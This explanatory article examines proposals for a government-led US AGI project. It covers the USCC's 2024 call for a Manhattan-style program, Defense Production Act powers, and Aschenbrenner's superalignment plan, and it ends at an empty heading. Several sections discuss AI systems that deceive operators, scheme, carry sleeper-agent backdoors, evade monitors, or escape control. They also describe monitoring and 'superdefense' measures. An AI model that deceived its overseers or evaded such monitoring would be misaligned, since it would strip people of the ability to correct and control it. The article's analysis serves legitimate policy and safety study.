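# Alignment Safeguards in Proposals for Defense-Led National AGI Projects

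## What a national AGI project would be

A national AGI project is a government-directed program to build artificial general intelligence, whether the government owns the laboratories or controls them through contracts and law. The idea entered official American debate in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Private companies lead the field today, so most proposals start from existing laboratories and concern how much control the government should take of them.

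### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human experts in every field. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, give two reasons for treating them together. First, a machine at human level would keep the advantages computers already have. For example, a machine that read English at a high-school level could memorize all of Wikipedia. Second, it might be able to do AI research and design a better successor, which could then design a better one still. A government project to build AGI might therefore produce superintelligence soon after it succeeded.

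Developers train such a system rather than writing its behavior line by line. They adjust a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the system's outputs score well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training a leading model is very expensive and copying it costs almost nothing, so theft is a central worry in this debate. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to keep their weights from determined foreign states without government help.

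Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue. It doesn't settle whose goals those are, so a system could faithfully carry out a general's orders and still act against the public interest. Nobody knows how hard alignment will be for systems smarter than their makers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said the difficulty could be anywhere from very easy to impossible.

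People fear that if alignment fails, the result could be loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term for the extreme case, in which AI disempowers humanity and probably causes its extinction. Barnett and Scher, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regard this as the default result if superintelligence arrives soon. One can worry about loss of control without accepting this much stronger claim.

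### Contracts, security rules and testing

Governments can direct AI companies in several ways without taking them over. Safety depends on who can order a training run, who can stop it, and who can release the resulting model.

The lightest form of control is the purchase contract. The government buys access to a model, and the company still decides what to train, when to pause and when to release. The two sides negotiate only the terms of use. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, for example, ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts adopt "any lawful use" language within 180 days (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). This language gives the military more say over deployment but doesn't give it any say over training.

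Security and testing requirements go further because they bind a company whether or not it sells to the government. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to disclose the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The order did not prescribe particular tests, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A stricter rule could require a model to pass a test before release, which would give officials a veto over deployment. If the rule also covered models still in training, officials could force a pause, but the company would still decide whether to begin training.

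### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct private industry toward military needs. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the act's three remaining titles. Title I contains the powers to compel companies. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and other authorities, including the information-gathering power that Biden used for his reporting rules.

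Under Title I, officials can place a "rated" order, which the supplier must fill before its ordinary customers' orders. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6* sets out two ratings, DO and DX. A DO order takes precedence over unrated orders, and a DX order takes precedence over both. An AI company would therefore have to serve the government first, but with the same model everyone else gets. Rozenshtein treats this use of Title I as settled law and regular practice.

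The president can also require a company to accept a contract it does not want, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary for national defense. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War. It has barely used the allocation power since, so there is little case law on its limits.

Allocation may be the most far-reaching of these powers for AI, because training the most advanced models takes enormous quantities of specialized chips. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president could direct so much computing power to one government project that no rival could train a comparable model. This would effectively ban private companies from training such models without changing who owns the companies. To control the general supply of a material, however, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defense,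 and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that whether the plan is feasible is disputed, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts.

It is also unclear whether the Act can make a company build something new. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) generally requires suppliers to accept these orders, but Rozenshtein notes that by default a supplier may refuse an order for an item it does not supply. The question became urgent on February 24, 2026, when Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic unless it dropped its limits on military use.

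Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have been making. The first was for the existing Claude model without the contractual restrictions. The government could call that the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government on this point. The second was for a Claude retrained to remove its safety restrictions. That looks much more like a new product, and ordering one would also raise an unsettled free-speech question, since a court might treat training decisions as expression. No court reached either issue that week. By that Friday, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

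At least on the narrower reading, the Act would leave a company's managers in charge of training, but the president would gain a say in which companies get chips for training and which customers the finished model serves first. The Act is meant to get things produced, so it is awkward to use for stopping anything. An official who wanted a pause would probably have to act indirectly, by sending the computing power elsewhere.

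The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed for some weeks in the autumn of 2025, and its next expiry date was September 30, 2026. On October 22 Trump invoked its financing powers for oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so the administration evidently regards at least that part as still in force. A House bill that cleared committee 41–0 in April would extend the Act to 2031 and limit the Title I priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would restrict the president less than it might appear to, since the president declares national emergencies.

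### Merger and ownership

In a merger, the government would bring the leading laboratories' staff, chips and model weights into one program and appoint the people who run it. Hastings-Woodhouse puts this at the extreme end of the range of government control. The program's leaders, and through them the executive branch, would decide when to train, pause and deploy. The leaders could slow down without losing ground to another American company, though they would still have to consider foreign rivals. Safety would then depend on whether the officials in charge learned of a danger in time and were willing to act on it.

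Nationalization in the strict sense, meaning outright ownership, would change less than one might expect, because a merged program already takes its orders from the government. It would end the shareholders' claims, the companies' right to sell the model commercially, and their ability to leave when a contract ended. It would also be harder to do legally. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority. The government would most likely have to buy the laboratories or ask Congress for a new law.

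The essay *Soft Nationalization* argues that consolidation into a single government-led project is unlikely on legal, political and practical grounds, and that the US government will instead increase its control over the laboratories one policy at a time as security concerns grow. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the United States as already on that path. If this is right, a national project may have no clear start date, and questions about its safeguards will come up well before anyone calls it a national project.

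### The Manhattan Project and the limits of the comparison

The US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 and put Leslie Groves, an officer of the Corps of Engineers, in command the following month. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. Groves was responsible for the whole project, but civilians did most of the scientific and industrial work. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which the University of California ran under contract. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and other firms ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The scientists tested the first bomb on July 16, 1945, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan that August. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took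 over the project at the start of 1947.

In the terms used above, the Manhattan Project was a merged program with substantial state ownership. The government owned the main plants, and private contractors ran them. That arrangement would transfer to AI fairly easily, but other parts of the model would not. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

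The Manhattan Project is an imperfect model for a national AGI project because private firms already build frontier AI, whereas no company was making atomic bombs in 1942. In 2020, Levin and Maas imagined a state AGI effort ten to a hundred times larger than any existing project, and effectively beyond private means. The Manhattan Project at its peak took about 0.4% of US economic output, which they scaled to roughly $80 billion a year. No AI laboratory then had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. That picture is now badly out of date. *Soft Nationalization* puts private funding for the frontier industry at more than $1 trillion and its workforce in the tens of thousands. Money is no longer the obvious thing a government would contribute, but a government could still provide legal force, secrecy and protection against foreign spies. It would also be taking over an established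 industry with customers across the economy.

Levin and Maas argue in their 2020 paper that a crash program helps only once researchers have broken a problem into pieces that many teams can work on at the same time. Nuclear physicists had done that by 1942. In 1932, spending even 40% of national output would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend it on. Whether AGI research has reached that point is a technical question, and a government could wrongly conclude that it has or that it hasn't.

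The end product is different as well. A bomb has one use and no aims of its own, and it stays under guard until someone with authority orders it moved. An AGI would be a general-purpose system that its builders kept revising and that many people might use at once for unrelated work. There might be no single test to show that the job was finished, as there was in July 1945. Someone who stole the weights would have a working model as soon as he had the chips to run it, whereas a spy who stole a bomb design still had to build the factories. Groves never had to ask whether the weapon would do what he intended once it was more capable than the people guarding it, so his project offers no precedent for alignment, though it does offer precedents for secrecy, dissent and command.

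### Who holds which view

The US-China commission wants the United States to reach AGI first and recommends a government-backed program. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted in 2024 that the US government would take charge of AGI development, thinks one secured project would be safer than several poorly secured laboratories racing each other. Barnett and Scher argue that a US project would bring an arms race and a high risk of war and loss of control, and they want governments to build the means for an internationally coordinated halt. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, prefer to keep several projects going under government regulation, partly because a single project would give so much power to a few people.

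## The case for racing to AGI first

### The recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on how economic ties with China affect American national security. On November 19, 2024, the commission sent Congress 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 commissioners approved the report and singled out ten recommendations as the most important. The first of the ten called on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

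The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." This definition sets two different targets, because a machine that only equaled people would not surpass the sharpest of them. One that surpassed them at every task would be close to superintelligence. Congress could not tell from this definition when the program would have succeeded, or whether the commission wanted funding for a machine more capable than the people overseeing it.

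The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority," with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually funds programs one year at a time. A multiyear contract lets an agency commit to purchases further ahead, so a company can start building a large data center with less fear of losing the agency's business in the next budget.

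The commission also wanted Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem." DX is the higher of the two Defense Production Act ratings, so a chipmaker would have to fill the AGI program's orders before DO-rated defense orders and commercial ones. The commission did not list the items, which could include chips, servers and perhaps the electrical equipment for data centers. A longer list would put more top-priority orders in competition with one another.

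Both steps would speed up companies that already exist. Despite the Manhattan Project label, the plan is closer to a very large purchasing program than to a merger of the laboratories. The commission did not propose a director equivalent to General Groves, or say who would order a training run, who could stop one, or who would hold the model weights. Tong's Reuters story on the release, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies.

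### What the commission left out

The recommendation is in the report's third chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024). The chapter spends more than 25 pages on AI, covering chips, cloud computing, models, data, military uses and robots. Those pages do not discuss alignment, loss of control, or the possibility that the United States might win the race and find that its AGI does not obey.

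The chapter does mention safety in other contexts. A text box covers China's part in international AI safety talks: the British summit in November 2023, an agreement that month between Presidents Biden and Xi to hold talks, a UN resolution in March 2024, and a closed meeting in Geneva that May. The commission calls this engagement "surface-level" and then discusses China's reluctance to limit military AI.

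The commission also describes several ways military AI can fail. An army with no data from real wars may train a system that gives false assessments. An enemy may poison the training data, and faster decisions may accelerate a crisis. The commission presents these problems mainly as reasons Chinese commanders might hesitate to rely on AI. So the commissioners knew that AI systems can fail the people who use them, but they did not apply this to the American program they recommended.

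Despite this silence, the commission did not argue that alignment is easy or that a project could skip it, and Congress could have written safety conditions into the contracts. The commission's mandate is the relationship with China, so it may have left the control problem to others. But few others in Washington were preparing to take it up. Axios (2025), introducing an interview with commissioners Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken that February, reported that neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate the industry much. If enacted as written, the recommendation would have required officials to move fast without requiring them to check what they were building.

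### Why being first might matter

Jacob Helberg, a USCC commissioner who was then also an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, made the central argument to Reuters, saying that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The USCC makes the same claim about technologies with first-mover advantages, and expects the leading country to gain the economic benefits far into this century. Since the 2024 report, Jay Clayton, whom Trump put in charge of his Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, has also spoken of the risk of not being first.

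This argument applies well to AI because AI has many uses. The commission cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. The commission also expects AI to help both militaries analyze data, make decisions faster and hit targets more accurately. In a war over Taiwan, for example, AI that sorted through satellite images and signal intercepts could help China find American forces quickly.

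These advantages might be temporary. The United States was first to build an atomic bomb, but its monopoly lasted four years. The case for racing becomes much stronger if AGI can do AI research, as Levin and Maas suggested it might, because a lead of a few months could then grow instead of shrinking. The commission does not make this argument in its AI chapter, though it would explain the urgency better than anything the chapter contains.

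Advocates of racing also care who would control AGI if the United States lost the race. In the introduction to its 2024 report, the USCC describes China's political system as demanding absolute loyalty to Xi Jinping and leaving few avenues for dissent. It thinks hardly anyone could now talk Xi out of an action that risked a catastrophic conflict. China has no independent legislature, court or press to check how he used an AGI under his command.

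Chinese regulators already shape models to suit the Communist Party. According to the commission, a company must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model gives "safe" answers. It must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will decline to answer, roughly half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Party. If AGI will greatly influence how people live, this is a good reason to prefer that someone else build it first.

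The argument can extend to technical safety, although the commission doesn't do this in the chapter. Officials who fear their leader may hide bad news from him. An engineer who thought a system was deceiving its operators would have nobody outside the chain of command to tell. China also declined to support a US-led declaration on responsible military AI in November 2023, and it made no public response the following May when an American official invited it to promise that only humans would control nuclear weapons. Finally, a country with a comfortable lead has time to stop and fix a problem, while a country that is behind will feel pressure to keep going. This is probably the best part of the safety argument, but it works only if the leading country actually stops, and the commission proposed nothing to make it do so.

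The evidence that China would be more reckless is mixed. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, whom the USCC cites, has observed that China's policy community favors keeping humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. China requires a government security review of generative AI services, though much of that review is censorship. Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, called a July 2024 Party document the clearest sign yet that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leadership. The American advantage comes largely from open criticism and independent institutions, and a secret national project would have less of both.

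Advocates must also weigh the benefit of being first against the risk that people lose control of the AGI. Suppose that a future with a US-controlled AGI is worth 100, one with a Chinese-controlled AGI is worth 20, and one in which people lose control is worth 0. Suppose also that without a crash program the United States has a 70% chance of being first, and that the risk of losing control is 10% whoever wins. The expected value without the program is 0.9 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20), or about 68. A crash program that raised the chance of being first to 90% would be worthwhile even if it raised the risk of losing control to 25%.

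Now suppose that the United States already has a 90% chance of being first and the program would raise it only to 95%. With the same values, the program is worth having only if the risk of losing control stays below about 14%. These figures are illustrative, and someone who expected a Chinese project to be more careless would accept a larger risk. Still, they show that the acceptable risk depends heavily on whether China is close behind and trying to build AGI.

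### Is China racing to AGI?

Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans should take this extremely seriously. The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for supporting evidence in the commission's report the day it was published and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. In the AI chapter, the commission describes China's AI plans in detail but never claims that Beijing has set out to build AGI. Helberg had not replied to Lovely's request for comment when Lovely published his criticism.

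The plans in the chapter are mostly industrial. In 2017 China's State Council issued a strategy to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to bring digital technology into traditional industries. Lovely pointed out that the 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or roughly $140 billion at the exchange rate the commission used. That target was in line with market forecasts for China and would be surprisingly modest for a government that expected to have AGI.

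Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3," which never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as a model. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the chapter closely, though they aren't evidence of Chinese intentions either way. Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

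Lovely's evidence has limits too. A plan from 2017 is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, and a government that had started a secret crash program would not announce it. Lovely acknowledged that official statements deserve some suspicion. The commissioners may also have known more than they published, since the USCC received classified briefings and can put what it learns in a classified annex. But the commission was asking Congress for something like a wartime mobilization, so it had to show that the race existed, and it did not do so in public.

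China is investing heavily in chips and data centers, which an AGI project would need, but so would ordinary cloud services, factories and surveillance. The USCC cites an estimate of more than $150 billion in state-led investment in semiconductors between 2014 and early 2024. A further government-backed fund of $47.5 billion followed in May 2024. By that June, the government had also put about $6.2 billion into a national network of data centers, and more than $28.4 billion had come from other sources. This spending shows that China wants to make its own AI hardware and have plenty of computing power, but not whether it intends to build AGI.

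In 2024 the commission itself judged that the United States led in most of the ingredients of AI. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put Chinese AI companies at least two years behind their American peers. But some analysts already rated the best Chinese models equal to OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which persuaded many observers that the gap was smaller than they had thought. A small gap makes it more plausible that China could win a race to AGI, but it isn't evidence that the Chinese government is pursuing one.

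In later testimony, however, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to make use of AI, not to achieve AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Chan described an effort that runs from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications. This is serious competition, but a country could compete in all of these areas for years without a crash program to build AGI.

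In the USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026), a staff working group gave a similar picture. It traced China's advantage to the data it collects by using AI across its manufacturing base. Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, reduce the computing power needed to do this. The working group therefore warned that even successful controls on the computing power used for training might not stop China from building an advantage in industrial AI. A Manhattan-style AGI program would do little to counter that advantage in the near term. Its supporters could answer that AGI would make a lead in factory data irrelevant, but this assumes that AGI will arrive soon enough to matter.

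The public evidence therefore supports the view that China is competing intensely in AI, but not Helberg's stronger claim. The case for trying to be first can still be made without that claim, because Beijing could change its mind, a private Chinese laboratory could pursue AGI without waiting for orders, and spies could steal an American model. These possibilities justify protecting the US lead and watching China closely, but they are weaker grounds for an emergency program, especially if announcing one would push China into the race.

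### What became of the recommendation

The commission can only advise Congress, and no known act of Congress has set up the program it proposed. The limits on priority ratings in the House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would be another, modest obstacle to the DX proposal.

The commission's later reports emphasized other matters. Its key recommendations in 2025 included US primacy in space, a task force against China-linked scam centers, and a Pentagon report on readiness to meet American obligations to Taiwan, according to Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. On November 18, 2026, the commission published 30 more recommendations, mainly about AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). They included strengthening semiconductor production and protecting sensitive data, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網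 reported in *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* (2026).

These accounts cover only part of each year's list, so they do not show whether the commission repeated, revised or dropped its call for an AGI program. The March 2026 working paper still used the 2024 definition of AGI, so the commission had at least kept the concept.

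## The 2024 prediction of a government takeover and its plan for superalignment

In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published on June 4, 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would end up running a Manhattan Project-style AGI program. Five months later, the US-China commission asked Congress for one. Aschenbrenner had spent the year before publishing the essays at OpenAI, researching how to align AI systems. Unlike the commission, he wrote at length about how to control the AI such a program would build. He thought this was an unsolved problem that could easily end in catastrophe, and he proposed a plan to address it.

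### What he predicted

Aschenbrenner considered AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible." His chapter *The Project* gives a timetable for the government's response. Around 2026 or 2027, frightened officials would begin asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. A project would be running by some point between late 2026 and 2028. AI systems would be automating AI research on a huge scale by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would exist by 2030.

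He expected the US government to act late and then very fast, as it did in early 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid to spending trillions of dollars within weeks. The trigger might be an AI system that helped a novice make a bioweapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading laboratories.

In the takeover Aschenbrenner described, the laboratories would merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), but the government would not necessarily own them. The Pentagon might deal with them as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, through a joint venture that also included the big cloud companies. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would pay for chips and power, and democratic allies would join. Aschenbrenner noted that private companies would have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since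 they may make parts of a nuclear weapon but may never possess a finished one. He also suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because Congress had not known about the original Manhattan Project.

He called his main claim descriptive, but he also argued that a government project was the only sane option. In his view, companies could not keep out Chinese spies on their own, and no chief executive should have sole command of superintelligence. He added that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the government's use of force, whereas the laboratories' special governance structures failed the first time they were tested.

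### Why human feedback stops working

Superalignment is the problem of aligning systems too capable for people to check their work directly. In 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team's four-year plan was to build a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Aschenbrenner worked with that team, and his chapter *Superalignment* develops the same idea.

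Developers at the time relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's behavior and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. This works only if the raters can tell good behavior from bad. If a model wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, a rater could not tell whether the code contained a hidden backdoor, and so could neither reward safe code nor penalize dangerous code. An early form of this problem had appeared by 2024. Pay for raters had risen from a few dollars to around $100 an hour for the hardest questions, because only experts could judge the answers.

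The danger grows when developers train a system by trial and error on long tasks. If they rewarded it for making money by running a business, it might learn to lie or commit fraud, since both can be profitable. Developers would want to add constraints such as honesty and obedience to the law, but they could not enforce these by rating its behavior once they could no longer follow what it was doing. Aschenbrenner worries that nobody yet knows how to instill any such constraints in a superhuman system, and he treats the choice of constraints as a separate question.

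### Aligning somewhat superhuman systems

People would begin by aligning the first systems able to automate AI research. Aschenbrenner expects even these to be somewhat superhuman, because AI abilities are uneven. By the time a system can match a human researcher at everything, it will be far better at some things, such as coding. He compares supervising such a system to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a PhD, and supervising a true superintelligence to a first grader supervising that person. He hopes that several methods together can close the smaller gap between people and the first systems.

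The simplest approach is to have expert raters judge a model's work, which is usually easier than doing the work. A paper may take months to write but only a couple of hours to assess, so the raters could catch a lot of misbehavior by a model somewhat smarter than they are. This has limits, since GPT-3 could not reliably have caught a malicious GPT-4.

Scalable oversight gives the raters AI assistants. Someone who would never find a bug in a million lines of code might confirm it easily once an assistant pointed to the right line. There are more elaborate versions:

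- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- In recursive reward modeling, people train assistants on tasks they can judge, then use those assistants to help judge harder tasks.
- In a prover-verifier game, one model must write solutions that a weaker model can check.
- In market-making, one model predicts what a person will eventually conclude, and another supplies arguments that would change the prediction.

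Aschenbrenner expects these methods to help when there is too much work for people to check. He is less hopeful about work that people cannot understand at all, like a model's explanation of quantum physics to someone who knows only Newtonian physics.

For that harder case, he proposes relying on generalization. People would supervise a model on problems they understand and study whether its good behavior carries over to problems they don't. This has some precedent, since models that raters have trained only on English examples tend to behave well in French too. At OpenAI, he and his colleagues studied an analogous problem by having a small model supervise a larger one, for example GPT-2 supervising GPT-4. Generalization closed some but not all of the performance gap between the two models.

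Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. Mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer the whole network from the bottom up, which Aschenbrenner considered a long shot for superhuman systems. Top-down methods look for something specific. CCS finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to truth, without anyone labeling statements as true or false. Researchers used ROME to locate a model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and change the location to Rome. Representation engineering and inference-time intervention detect patterns associated with behaviors such as lying and adjust them to change how the model behaves. Aschenbrenner hoped these techniques would lead to an "AI lie detector," though he doubted that they would scale to very superhuman models.

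Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This helps only while the text remains readable and reflects the reasoning that produces the answer.

Finally, developers would test their own methods by planting a backdoor or a bad goal in a model and checking whether safety training removed it. Early experiments suggested that such "sleeper agents" could survive the training. The plan depends heavily on measurements like these, because developers would use them to judge whether it was safe to continue, but Aschenbrenner thought the science of measuring alignment was still at an early stage.

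### Automated researchers and further defenses

If people could trust the somewhat superhuman systems, those systems would take over alignment research. Aschenbrenner saw no way for people to align a true superintelligence directly. Millions of automated researchers, each better than the best human researchers, would work on aligning their more capable successors. He wanted laboratories to commit a large fraction of their computing power to this work if necessary, and to have extremely high confidence in their methods before each tenfold increase in effective computing power.

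He expected some failures, so he added a layer of protections he called "superdefense." Engineers would build and test the system on an air-gapped cluster, a group of computers with no connection to outside networks, and sensitive actions would need approval from several people. Other AI systems, including weaker ones that developers trusted more, would monitor its outputs, reasoning, code and network activity. This monitoring might take as much computing power as running the system itself.

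Developers would also try to make failures less harmful. They could remove biology and chemistry from the training data, so that a rogue system would find it harder to design a weapon. They would wait as long as possible before using the riskiest kind of training, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for long-term outcomes. They would avoid training a model against their monitoring tools, since it might learn to evade them. Aschenbrenner admitted that a true superintelligence could probably defeat almost any of these measures, but he thought they would give developers more time. Military use would strain these measures, so he suggested keeping the system in an isolated laboratory and deploying only the weapons it invented.

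### Why the plan needs a lead

Automated research makes the plan possible but leaves very little time to carry it out. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that automated researchers could compress ten years of algorithmic progress into less than one year. Systems might go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in that time. The first AGIs may reason in readable English, but he expects their successors to use something more efficient. Developers would then lose one of their best ways of catching deception just as failures became catastrophic.

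The extra time for safety work has to come from the project's lead over its nearest rival. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner proposes to "cash in" parts of the lead, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get better assurances of safety. He thinks this would be possible with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one.

Theft could eliminate the lead overnight, because a country that stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it could probably succeed even after a private crash effort to protect them. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the probability down to single digits.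 The takeover and the alignment plan are therefore tied together, because government security would preserve the lead and the project would use that lead to work on alignment.

But strong security would also slow alignment research. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, researchers would have to wait for approval before running some experiments and could not run others at all, because the data might reveal too much about the weights. Aschenbrenner replies that research at 90% of full speed is better than faster research that China immediately steals. This is a good answer if the only concern is staying ahead of China, but it doesn't show that alignment researchers could work well under these restrictions, and the lead is meant largely to help them do that work.

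### Trusting AI to align AI

The plan depends on people trusting AI systems to align other AI systems. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, an online guide to the essays, asks why 100 million AGIs would listen to people. Aschenbrenner raises the same worry and proposes establishing trust in the somewhat superhuman systems first, while people can still partly check them, and falling back on superdefense if that trust proves mistaken. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, distinguishes between evaluating research and evaluating the process that produced it. Aschenbrenner's plan would need both, since people could not check every result and would have to rely partly on their confidence in the AI systems doing the research.

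Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automating alignment research could go badly wrong even if the AI systems doing it have no hidden aims. Alignment research involves many judgments for which there is no clear standard and on which people are systematically unreliable. One example is how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about a more capable one. If developers train AI systems to win human approval on such questions, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that while other sciences can usually correct their mistakes through later experiments, an overly optimistic alignment assessment could lead to the deployment of a misaligned system before anyone found the error.

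Errors can also arise when people combine individually sound results. Suppose ten automated studies each find evidence that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), and each finding is twice as likely if the model is safe. Starting from even odds, ten independent findings would leave about a 0.1% chance that the model is scheming. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption, they may provide no more evidence than a single finding, which would leave a 33% chance. These numbers are illustrative, but Bowkis and colleagues expect such overlap to be worse with automated research, because the AI researchers share weights and training data.

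Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this problem. He worried that alignment research had fewer trustworthy metrics than capabilities research and said people would need strong guarantees before relying on automated work, but he did not explain how to get them. Bowkis and colleagues also consider two of his main tools, generalization and scalable oversight, to be the leading candidates, but find unsolved problems in both. Researchers cannot directly measure how well good judgment generalizes to questions whose answers they cannot evaluate. Methods like debate break a problem into parts but have no satisfactory way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated.

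### Spending the lead without feeding the race

Six extra months can make a system safer only if leaders choose to use them, and Aschenbrenner gives leaders strong reasons not to. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he says that a lead of only months could be militarily decisive, and he dismisses a safety treaty with China because both sides would be too tempted to race ahead. An American president with a lead would feel much the same temptation, and might also fear that the lead was smaller than it looked. A long lead would reduce this pressure only if the president believed it was long.

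Aschenbrenner did not claim that leaders would choose well. He thought no laboratory had shown much willingness to make large sacrifices for safety, and he was not confident that a government project would be competent. He still preferred the government because he thought competition could push private laboratories to rush. In *Parting Thoughts*, he wrote that "there is no crack team coming to handle this." He wanted officials to take the approval of each new generation of superintelligence as seriously as the decision to launch a military operation. This is a sensible standard, but he proposed no rule that would force anyone to stop.

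The forecast might also encourage the race it describes. If Americans announce that superintelligence will decide who dominates the world, Chinese leaders may believe them. Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party probably had not yet grasped the full importance of AGI. But he argued that it would soon notice anyway, as AI revenue grew rapidly and companies built trillion-dollar clusters, so the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort. He also considered the government project inevitable and thought starting early would be less chaotic than starting late.

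This answer is weaker if China can notice AGI without launching a crash program to build it. Kyle Chan's 2026 testimony suggests that Chinese policymakers were still mainly interested in using AI. Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the subject, since he founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024). That is a reason to check his forecast against events, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

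### The prediction against events

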